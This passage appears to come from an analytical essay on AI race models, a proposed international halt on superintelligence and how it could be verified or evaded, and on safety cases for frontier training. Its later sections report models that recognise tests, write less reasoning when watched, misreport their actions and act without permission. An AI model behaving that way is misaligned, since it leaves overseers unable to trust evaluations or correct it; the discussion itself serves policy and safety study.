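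Each team weighs how much cutting safety raises its chance of winning against how much it raises the chance of disaster if it wins. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing its own level of safety. If the teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own, each chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Safety is lower when there are more teams (*n*) and when they dislike each other more (*e*).

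They compare this with two other cases. In one, each team knows only its own capability, and in the other, every team knows everyone's. With maximum enmity (*e* = 1) and μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information is harmful here because teams can use it to judge when cutting corners is worthwhile. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too, which doesn't happen often. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader can't take many safety precautions without losing its lead if the runner-up is just behind, and close races are common.

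More teams usually raise the risk, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 19 to 44 per cent at μ = 2, but lowers it from 3 to about 1 per cent at μ = 5. With more teams in the race, a weak team that took large risks is less likely to win.

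The model is more useful for understanding careful racing than restraint, because in it no team can stay out and somebody always builds the AI. It also assumes that a team can choose full safety if it is willing to risk losing. If nobody yet knows how to build a superhuman agent safely, as MIRI believes, teams don't have that option, and reducing competition would help only by giving people time to find a safe method.

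Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, corrected the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Research involves luck, so in their model of two states a better score only improves the chance of winning. How much it does so depends on the *decisiveness* of the race, *m*. If the two scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

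e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where e is the mathematical constant and not enmity. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1 and an 88 per cent chance when *m* is 10.

This changes the result about information. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in a very decisive race, with *m* above about 6 in the main example. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer because a state that learns it is far behind may stop competing, while close rivals have less to gain from cutting corners. Knowing nothing remains the safest case, but no government can choose that as a policy. If this is right, openness about AI would help most while researchers are still unsure what works, and could do harm near the end of a race.

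Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's tests, not just the winner's, can cause a disaster. Both states then take less care, because each bears the burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with its rival. This version fits AI better than the original model, since a superhuman agent could also escape from the second-best laboratory. They also find that a democracy takes less care when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, assuming that autocracies mind disasters less.

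Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to show the effect of a false belief about a rival. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the United States Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The Americans went on to build over a thousand by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues match this and three other historical cases to their predictions, but they chose the cases to illustrate the model, so the match is weak evidence for it. The continued build-up after 1961 suggests that correcting a false belief may not stop a race that has already started.

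Other models look at the gap between the leader and the country behind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country that is behind does not use a risky technology until it has caught up, if it is only moderately hostile to the leader or not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the wider result that a large gap increases the risk between bitter enemies and reduces it between milder rivals. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the country behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain is self-enforcing because each side would lose something by leaving. However, when the rewards for being ahead are high, it works only for some sizes of gap.

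*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to three AI companies. Its main figures come from a scenario in which development at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, while a government cap on risk, backed by outside assessments, cuts the chance to about 40 per cent. These figures are assumptions, not estimates of real risk. In every case the paper reports, removing the contest between the companies before correcting anything else closes most of the gap between racing and coordination. If this result holds, an agreement to share the rewards could achieve much of what people usually expect from speed limits.

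### Whether a few leaders could agree

Grace thinks people make coordination sound harder than it is by imagining a worldwide treaty that everyone is always tempted to break. Much coordinated behaviour needs no treaty. Hardly anybody eats sand, for example, because hardly anybody would gain by it. If advanced AI would be bad even for the people who built it, spreading good information might be enough to stop most of them. Many countries facing the same danger might also pass similar laws separately. She gives the example of human genetic modification, which might make countries more competitive. As far as she knows, they have barely pursued it, even without an explicit agreement.

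The comparison with sand is poor because many people expect AI to make them rich. Grace reports that the median machine learning researcher in surveys puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 per cent. This is alarmingly high, but in the worked example a leader who put the risk of building at 10 per cent would still build while rivals held back. The same leader could still want an enforceable treaty, because a race in which every builder carried a 10 per cent risk would be worth about 0.68, while restraint that cut the risk to 1 per cent would be worth 0.74. At this level of concern, better information would help people agree to penalties but wouldn't remove the need for them.

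Her argument about China is more persuasive. If only the fear that China would carry on keeps the United States from slowing down, China is very well placed to reduce the danger, because it could propose that both slow down and expect the Americans to accept. People who treat the rival's behaviour as fixed tend to overlook this option. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise argue that no country is certain to race and that refusing to race makes others less likely to do so.

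In *An easy coordination problem?* (April 2026), Grace names four people who say that AI poses a huge risk while leading companies that build it: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. She asks whether the four, if they discussed it, really couldn't agree on a pause, win over the other people they needed, and work out how to enforce it. China's leader would have to agree too, but she doubts that he is beyond all reason or that the four have nothing he wants.

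With five parties, each depends on four others and, on the figures used above, would have to think each of them about 82 per cent reliable. That level of trust is demanding, but five people who can phone one another are more likely to reach it than dozens of governments.

One objection is that most of these leaders need other people's support to stay in power. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis depend on investors, boards or a parent company, which may support them only as long as their AI keeps improving. If one of them promised to stop, the people above him might replace him with someone who would carry on. Musk owns more of his company, but he also needs capital from investors who expect growth. China's leader probably depends least on progress in AI, so his promise may be the easiest to keep.

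This makes a private pact fragile, but it is a much weaker objection to asking for a law, because investors have less reason to dismiss a chief executive for obeying a rule that binds every competitor. Borrowed power might be enough for the four to press their governments for such a rule.

The leaders may also disagree about the danger, even though they use similar words. One may think alignment is fairly easy for a careful company, which would make a race between careful companies mostly a contest for the largest share. Another may exaggerate the danger because investors take it as a sign of a powerful product. A leader who puts the risk at 10 per cent and one who puts it at 60 could give the same public warning, but in the worked example those estimates lead to opposite choices. It would be more informative to know what each leader would do if all the others had verifiably stopped.

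The hardest leaders to persuade may be those who expect to be the safer builder. Altman and Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing advanced AI first, and a company can easily think that safety depends on building before a careless competitor does. Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, though at least one of them must be wrong. In the worked example, if you were certain that your rival's system would kill everyone, you would need to be 59 per cent confident that the rival would hold back before doing so yourself, up from 46 per cent. You would still prefer to hold back if you believed the rival would. But if you also put the risk from your own system at 30 per cent, you would build whatever the rival did.

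A leader may also dislike sharing power. In the example, a shared order is worth 0.75 when *v* is 0.5, but a leader who valued it below about 0.56 would rush even if the rival held back. Such a leader might prefer an even chance of controlling everything, with a small risk of extinction, to certain control of half.

Grace replies that being more careful than your rival is no use if you can't make your own system safe. She also argues that slowing down can be the better choice even when the rival races. In one of her models, an unaligned AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and your rival does no safety work. If you race as well, you have an even chance of winning, but neither of you has done any safety work. If you put everything into safety, you are certain to lose, but half of your work carries over to the rival's system. Assuming this halves the risk of doom to 3.5 per cent,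 the extra safety is worth more in her model than the lost chance of winning.

The result depends heavily on the rival using the safety-minded company's work. A rival that ignored it would still win and would be just as dangerous as before. The case for a safety-minded company to slow down alone is therefore strongest when its methods are easy to copy and its rivals have some reason to adopt them.

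## Whether restraint can be verified and kept up

Unlike a company that slows down by itself, rivals that agree to slow down together need *verification*, a way to check that the others are keeping the agreement. Without it, each will suspect the others of building in secret, and suspicion alone could restart the race.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI's Technical Governance Team drafted such an agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose a halt led by the United States and China that would last as long as the danger does, potentially for decades. The draft's articles are specific enough that readers can assess whether each one could be verified and how long it would work.

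### What the draft forbids

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They limit the computing that goes into training instead, measured in operations, the individual arithmetical steps that chips perform:

- Training with fewer than 10²² operations needs no permission.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
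- Nobody may train an AI with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Nobody may add more than 10²³ operations of further training to a model that existed before the agreement.

The main limit is below the amount of computation leading developers already use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. People could keep running those models, and a technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and set them low to allow for better training methods.

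That room is shrinking as training becomes more efficient, yet MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, published in May 2026, repeats the same limits. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a run of 10²⁴ operations in October 2026 achieves about as much as a run of 3.4 × 10²⁴ did in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3 took less than that to train.

The draft would control chips as well as training. Anyone with a cluster equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility where inspectors could monitor its use. MIRI compares a cluster of this size to that of a well-funded university laboratory. Owners would still own their chips and could use them remotely. Governments would have 120 days to move all such clusters into declared facilities, although the draft's own timetable allows two years to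 find the smallest. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making them.

Better methods can improve AI even if computing power stays the same, so the draft also restricts research on training general-purpose AI more efficiently, spreading training over many sites, and designing and manufacturing better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

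Countries that sign would not sell AI chips, or the machines for making them, to countries that refuse. Scher and colleagues hope this will persuade most countries to join. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if only the United States and China paused, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

If any country tried to build a superintelligence, even one that hadn't signed the agreement, the signatories would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. If these failed, they could sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize the chips or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. The attacker would have to say publicly what would make it stop, and the other signatories would agree not to treat the attack as aggression. A country could leave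 the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and it would still face attack if it then tried to build a superintelligence.

The draft is weakest between the two leading powers, where it matters most. The United States and China would form the governing council, which decides only by consensus. A surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the council's approval, so as the text stands, either country could block one on its own territory. Doing so would look suspicious, and inspectors would still have continuous access to declared facilities. But each country would depend mostly on its own spies and satellites to find undeclared facilities in the other, and if it found one, it might have to choose between doing nothing and attacking a nuclear power.

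### What inspectors can see

The largest AI data centres are hard to hide. One H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city. Satellites can detect the transmission lines and waste heat. Inspectors could also visit sites with another reason to use that much power, such as aluminium smelters, to check for hidden AI chips.

Smaller clusters are harder to find, but they can still do a lot of training. Scher and colleagues give these estimates, assuming efficient use of the chips:

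| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | How hard it is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Starting to become difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Difficult |

A cluster of 1,000 chips, which inspectors might not find, could therefore break the main limit in less than two weeks. One such run wouldn't be a catastrophe, because the limit is below the level that Scher and colleagues think is dangerous with current methods. Such a run would become more serious as methods improved.

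Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking AI chips instead of relying on finding secret buildings. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, and about 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts, so a government could hide the chips in one of those. But fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count new chips as they are made.

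That doesn't help with chips that companies have already sold. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If the true number is near the top of that range, the agreement would start with a large hidden stock. AI chips usually last only a few years, so the stock would shrink, and this part of verification could get easier while others got harder.

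Inspectors who know where the chips are still have to find out what people are doing with them. The draft allows companies to run existing models but not to train large new ones, and the same chips can do both. Scher and Thiergart's most promising method relies on chips exchanging far more data when training a model than when running one for users. Inspectors could put the chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and only slow ones to the outside. The groups could then run existing models but couldn't efficiently train a large one together.

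Measuring how hard the chips are working is less reliable. In Scher and Thiergart's example, training uses 40 per cent of the chips' capacity and answering questions uses 20 per cent. A cheat could disguise training by slowing it down until it also used 20 per cent. The training would then take twice as long, which a determined government might accept. Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the declared work to check that the results match, but they would need a data centre that both countries trusted, and nobody has built one.

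Better verification tools are possible but not ready. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fitting existing chips with secure monitoring devices would take one to three years, and that replacing them with more secure chips would take two to five. Until then, governments would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres or switch the chips off. Because both could start quickly, the lack of better tools is only a weak reason to think verification is impossible, though it is a reason to expect an intrusive agreement at first.

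### Small clusters and small teams

A government could also divide one large training run among many sites. Scher and Thiergart describe using 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each instead of one very visible site with 100,000. A state that wanted to cheat could easily pay for this, even if it made the run 30 per cent more expensive. Google has already trained models across several data centres, though over much faster connections than a secret project might have.

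*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise finds that inspections for hidden clusters become less useful as this kind of training improves. Whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still work, because they don't depend on the size of the site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers the sea floor as a hiding place. It was unclear whether anyone could build there on the necessary scale, and nobody had seriously studied how to detect such a site.

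Research is harder to check than computing, because a new training method may begin as an idea in somebody's head and need only modest experiments. Under the draft, inspectors would interview people who used to do restricted research, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would have legal protection and a right to asylum for themselves and their families.

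Whistleblowing is much more likely to expose a large secret project than a small one. Suppose each member of a project independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in any year. With 200 members, the chance that nobody reports it for two years is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent. With five members, it is about 90 per cent. A government would choose people it expected to stay silent, which would improve a large project's chance of staying secret. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could work on a different approach to AI without being noticed.

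The amount of surveillance needed depends on how many people could make a dangerous discovery. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions know the technical basics of AI. Governments could interview 5,000 people without changing society much. Watching everyone who knows the basics would be close to the surveillance that Carlsmith fears, and nearly all of those people would have done nothing wrong.

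Officials could also change which research is restricted. If waiting posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could change the definition immediately. The change would need the council's approval only to last beyond 30 days. A researcher could start a project legally and find a week later that it was forbidden. Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible, but the people enforcing them would have a strong reason to widen them whenever they were unsure.

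### How fast a halt would erode

*Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less computing power. It weakens a halt because a cluster too small to be dangerous this year may be large enough in a few years.

Suppose everyone stops at the present frontier except a violator with a fraction *f* of the computing that the leading developers used. If methods become *g* times as efficient each year, the violator can match the frozen frontier after

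log(1/*f*) / log(*g*) years.

If the computing needed halves every 8 months, a violator with 10 per cent needs it to halve about 3.3 times, which takes 27 months. The time is shorter if methods improve faster:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Violator with 10% of the frontier's computing | Violator with 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times (halving every 8 months) | 27 months | 53 months |
| 3.5 times | 22 months | 44 months |
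| 6 times | 15 months | 31 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 24 months |

Estimates of the actual rate vary widely. The 8-month figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) re-examines. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5 times a year from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. This estimate has the advantage of including improvements made after the main stage of training, but a key step relies on only two families of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models directly and gets between 2 and 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, by a method it calls quite unreliable. A sixfold gain is therefore believable, but the evidence for a gain near threefold is better.

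If the frontier uses 100,000 H100s, inspectors would probably notice a violator with 10 per cent as many (10,000), but might miss one with 1 per cent (1,000). So even if verification worked about as well as Scher and colleagues expect, a hidden project with 1,000 chips could match the old frontier in roughly four and a half years at the 8-month rate, or two and a half at the sixfold rate. If the frontier were larger, 1,000 chips would be a smaller share of it, so the project would take longer to catch up and inspectors would have more time to find it.

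Building a superhuman agent could take more computing than matching the old frontier. If it took 100 times the frontier's computing with the methods known at the start of the halt, the violator with 1 per cent would need methods 10,000 times as efficient. Developing them would take about nine years at the 8-month rate and five at the sixfold rate. Nobody knows the right multiple, so a cautious government would have to plan for the shorter times.

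A halt might slow algorithmic progress considerably. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that much of the apparently steady progress comes from growth in computing. The computing used for notable models has grown about fourfold a year, and some methods bring their full benefit only in very large training runs. By the paper's extrapolation, most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two such methods, a new type of network called the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. If so, progress would slow once computing stopped growing, and a violator with a small cluster would gain less from new methods than the usual estimates imply.

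The ban on research would slow it further, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. If the halving time went from 8 months to 24, the violator with 10 per cent would need almost seven years to catch up and the one with 1 per cent about thirteen. These would be good results, but they depend on the ban working in secret state laboratories as well as in universities.

Progress can also come in jumps. According to Scher and colleagues, Ho's study found that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. One discovery of that size would shorten the wait for a violator with 10 per cent of the computing needed from 27 months to about four, and the other parties might not know about it.

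Automated research could shorten the halving time. If it fell from 8 months to 4, the waiting times would drop to 13 and 27 months. Scher and colleagues therefore want the halt to begin before AI can do much of the work of improving AI. After that, governments would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, and use is much harder to check. In August 2025 they thought existing models weren't obviously capable enough to be a problem. By September 2026 Anthropic was measuring how much of its own AI research it had automated, so their judgement needs revisiting.

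If progress continued at a factor of three a year, the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall at the same rate to give the same protection, from 16 H100s to about five after one year and less than one after three. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computers, so the limit would fall to a single home computer after about three and a half to four and a half years. Scher and colleagues don't know whether anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try. This is their main argument for restricting research, because governments that don't monitor a few thousand researchers now may later have to monitor everyone's computer.

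### What "sustained" means

Even an agreement that nobody cheats on can fall apart. If it has the same chance *q* of collapsing every year, its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *q*)ⁿ:

| Yearly chance of collapse | Chance of lasting 10 years | Chance of lasting 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 55% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% |

For the agreement to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting 30 years, its risk of collapse would have to be about 0.35 per cent a year. That figure would have to include the combined risk from changes of government, wars, recessions and false alarms.

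The real risk would change over time. It might fall as inspectors gained experience and governments got used to the rules, but it might rise because better methods would let each country cheat with less computing and give it more reason to suspect the others. Scher and colleagues point out that leaders might eventually compare the risk of a rival's hidden project with the risk of abandoning the agreement and building first. The agreement could then end in a race even if no rival had a hidden project.

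If the agreement collapsed, a race could also start very quickly, because the draft lets countries keep their chips. On Scher and colleagues' figures, a country with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run 100 times larger than the main limit in about 12 days. They accept this risk so that people can keep using existing AI. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country that changed its mind might need a decade or more to rebuild.

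MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that rivals would still cooperate, comparing the agreement to a military alliance against a common enemy. The United States and the Soviet Union fought Germany together despite their ideological differences, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, MIRI points to the scale of the Second World War, which at its peak cost the United States more than 40 per cent of its annual GDP. MIRI expects preventing superintelligence to cost far less.

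MIRI lists seven alliances, from the Greek cities that fought Persia to the campaign against the Islamic State. They are good evidence that enemies can cooperate when both feel threatened, but poor evidence that they can do so for decades. By MIRI's own dates, the longest alliance lasted ten years and three lasted about two. MIRI accepts that coalitions last only as long as the threat, and sees the coalition it proposes as a temporary one that would use the time to solve the underlying problems.

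In those wars, everyone could see the enemy and knew when it had lost. A successful halt would leave no such clear evidence of a threat or its defeat. After ten years without a disaster, some politicians would say that the agreement had saved the world and others that there had never been any danger, and voters would find it hard to tell who was right. MIRI acknowledges that the threat may not look clear or external, and expects it to become clearer with time. That is plausible while AI is advancing, but a halt would stop the advances that were making people afraid.

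Scher and colleagues also say that technical developments could defeat the agreement, such as a new approach to AI that needs little computing, since the draft controls AI mainly through chips. Delay could defeat it too, because more chips will be in circulation and governments may start building secret data centres. In November 2025 they thought the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments put it into effect immediately, but they said the political will for it did not exist.

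### Deterrence by sabotage

Some people think states could restrain each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang describe what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Rivals' threats to sabotage a country's AI project, for example with a cyberattack, would deter it from trying to gain a decisive advantage through AI. They say they aren't recommending attacks, and compare their work to Cold War analysis of nuclear deterrence.

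One advantage of this arrangement is that it requires no joint institution. Another is that even a government that doubts the danger of misaligned AI might want to stop its rival from becoming all-powerful. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that the arrangement may arise by default. The threats could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip factories.

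For the arrangement to be stable, each side must be able to detect the other's dangerous projects and disable them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that countries could improve both abilities. But both have to be reliable. If a country had a 70 per cent chance of noticing a dangerous project in time and a 70 per cent chance of disabling it once noticed, the project would still survive about half the time, and a leader who badly wanted to win might accept those odds.

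The threat of sabotage also encourages countries to bury their data centres, spread their training over many sites and keep their research secret, which makes them harder to deter. Their rivals would then see less, and might attack early while they still could. Nuclear deterrence doesn't break down so easily, because a country with missiles in submarines can retaliate even after a successful first strike against it. A country whose rival had finished an obedient superhuman agent might have no way to retaliate.

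Governments would also find it hard to know when to attack. AI improves in many small steps, and no obvious event separates an acceptable project from an intolerable one. If governments drew the line in different places, one could cross another's without meaning to. An accidental fire at a data centre might look like sabotage and provoke a response.

MIRI adds that some people can't be deterred, because they believe the winner of the race will gain unlimited wealth and power. It thinks the only answer is to make building impossible for them. This is a fair objection to relying on threats alone, but it also applies to part of MIRI's plan, since its draft agreement relies on the same cyberattacks and air strikes as a last resort. The agreement would also provide a shared inventory of chips, regular inspections, agreed limits and a chance to explain a misunderstanding before anybody attacks.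 Deterrence lacks these safeguards, so the threat of sabotage would probably be safer as the last step of an agreement than as a substitute for one.

### Which durations the evidence supports

There is fairly good evidence that a halt of two or three years could be verified and kept up, if the United States and China both want it and it starts before AI can do most AI research. Inspectors could begin with physical access and existing technology. They would probably find any cluster with a tenth of the frontier's chips, and at the 8-month rate a violator with that many chips would need more than two years to catch up. The main danger in this period would be the stock of smuggled or undeclared chips.

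The evidence that a halt could last five to ten years is much weaker. By then, clusters that inspectors could easily have missed might be able to train models as capable as the best from before the halt, unless the halt had slowed algorithmic progress to perhaps a third of its recent pace. There are reasons to expect a slowdown, but no one has tested a ban on AI research, and one large discovery could undo years of success. The agreement would also have to survive several US elections, and its supporters would have to make the case for it again at least once, to people who had never seen the danger.

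The verification research does not show that a halt could last several decades while the chips and factories remain. Such a halt would need a yearly risk of collapse well below 1 per cent. It would also need either almost no progress in AI methods or monitoring of ordinary computers. Governments could make a halt more likely to last by dismantling the hardware, as Krueger proposes, but they would also give up most current uses of AI.

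## How much alignment knowledge restraint requires

Most advocates of restraint want it to give safety researchers more time, so its value depends partly on what people learn before it ends. Carlsmith argues that safe AI development needs restraint, progress on safety, and the ability to evaluate risk. Rivals can agree to restrain themselves, but they would still have to work out which systems inspectors should forbid, how to show that a new design is safe enough to permit, and how to make one.

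### Knowing what to forbid

A rule against dangerous systems needs a measurement that inspectors can take before the system is finished. MIRI's draft treaty uses computing power. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested a measure closer to ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The thresholds would be based on perplexity combined with other evaluations.

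Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing between eight equally likely continuations, so a lower number is better. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore have very different abilities. OpenAI also used internal code to calculate the values it published, so outsiders can't verify them.

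Governments can act before they know exactly where the danger starts by banning more than may be necessary. Suppose researchers know only that training runs become dangerous somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10²⁹ operations. Cautious governments would have to ban runs above 10²⁶, even though runs a thousand times larger might be harmless. If better research narrowed the range to between 10²⁸ and 10²⁹, equally cautious governments could allow runs a hundred times larger. In *The Singapore Consensus*, a set of research priorities, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) likewise hope that more precise risk assessment will reduce the need for large safety margins. A wider ban requires governments to give up more, which makes them less likely to agree to it.

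### Judging a safety case

Evidence that a system is safe enough to permit is much harder for a regulator to get than evidence that it may be dangerous, which is what the regulator needs to forbid it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as normally being about deploying a system in a given context. A safety case for training has to cover a system that doesn't yet exist in its final form.

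OpenAI proposed something close to this on 28 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the process strengthens whatever scores well. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

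The guidelines cover training a model to behave well, containing it and monitoring it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes two that affect whether evidence about a model's behaviour can be trusted. Developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further progress. They should also keep automated graders from seeing a model's written reasoning, because a model graded on its reasoning may learn to hide its plans. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal use or public release.

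Under OpenAI's guidelines, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would have to approve each run after someone had written a dissent. All three work for OpenAI, which wants the run to go ahead. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newsletter writer thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff to the approvers. He thinks the guidelines would be a large improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but that even the complete list wouldn't make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

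So far, tests have been better at finding faults than at ruling them out. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and that it went ahead without users' permission. The tests gave a clear reason to withhold that model, but they were much less helpful about its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released. According to Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, around half the time GPT-6 Astra detected that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether it was safe.

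Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if dangerous models can recognise the test and behave well during it. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, safe models always pass, and the test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models. A model that passes then has about a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models recognise the test half the time and behave well whenever they do, the test catches only 45 per cent of them, and a model that passes has about a 12 per cent chance of being dangerous.

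Some tests are probably much easier for a model to recognise than others, so developers can't assume that it will eventually miss one if they keep repeating the test, as it would if recognition were a matter of luck. To find out whether a model would seize power, they would have to offer it what looked like a real opportunity, and a capable model may be best at recognising exactly that kind of test.

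Astra's shorter reasoning is a separate problem. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves it out. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on monitorability because it has found that models get harder to monitor as they become more capable. If this trend continues, safety cases will rest on weaker evidence as the systems they cover become more dangerous.

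A developer can rely on containment instead. OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depends heavily on sandboxes and on cutting its training clusters off from the internet. It also tests these barriers by having its strongest models try to break out. If the barriers hold, that is reasonable evidence that they would contain a model no more capable than those attackers, but much weaker evidence that they would contain a superhuman agent.

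A good safety case also has to inform the decision-maker. Barrett and colleagues warn that people increasingly make these decisions under time pressure, and that AI can write documents that look coherent even when no one understands the system. They would ask the decision-maker to explain the argument, reason from it, use it to make predictions, challenge it, revise it, and list whatever remains unclear. They designed tests of this kind for an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, but haven't yet given them to anyone.

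David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, thinks the problem involves more than rules. According to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he resigned and said that AI companies weren't nearly careful enough and that people needed to talk about their culture. A company determined to launch a product can treat a safety case as a formality, and an outside regulator without its own technical knowledge would find this hard to detect.

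### Approval between rivals

Within one country, Carlsmith would have a neutral regulator judge safety cases, much as the US Food and Drug Administration judges the evidence for new medicines. Between rival states, the evidence in those cases could leak to secret projects abroad, so each approval might shorten how long restraint could last. Such projects are a realistic worry, since the Soviet Union ran a huge bioweapons programme for years despite the Biological Weapons Convention.

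A leak could do a lot of harm. With efficiency doubling every eight months, a hidden project with 1 per cent of the frontier's computing power would catch up in about 53 months. If a leaked safety case revealed a method that cut the computing needed by a factor of three, the project would catch up about 13 months sooner. By contrast, a leaked aircraft design might cost its owner sales, but it wouldn't hasten a worldwide catastrophe.

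Governments could avoid the problem by sharing all their methods, but the leading country would have to give up its advantage, and Carlsmith expects that country's security officials to resist. Governments could also agree never to approve anything, which would turn conditional restraint into a halt.

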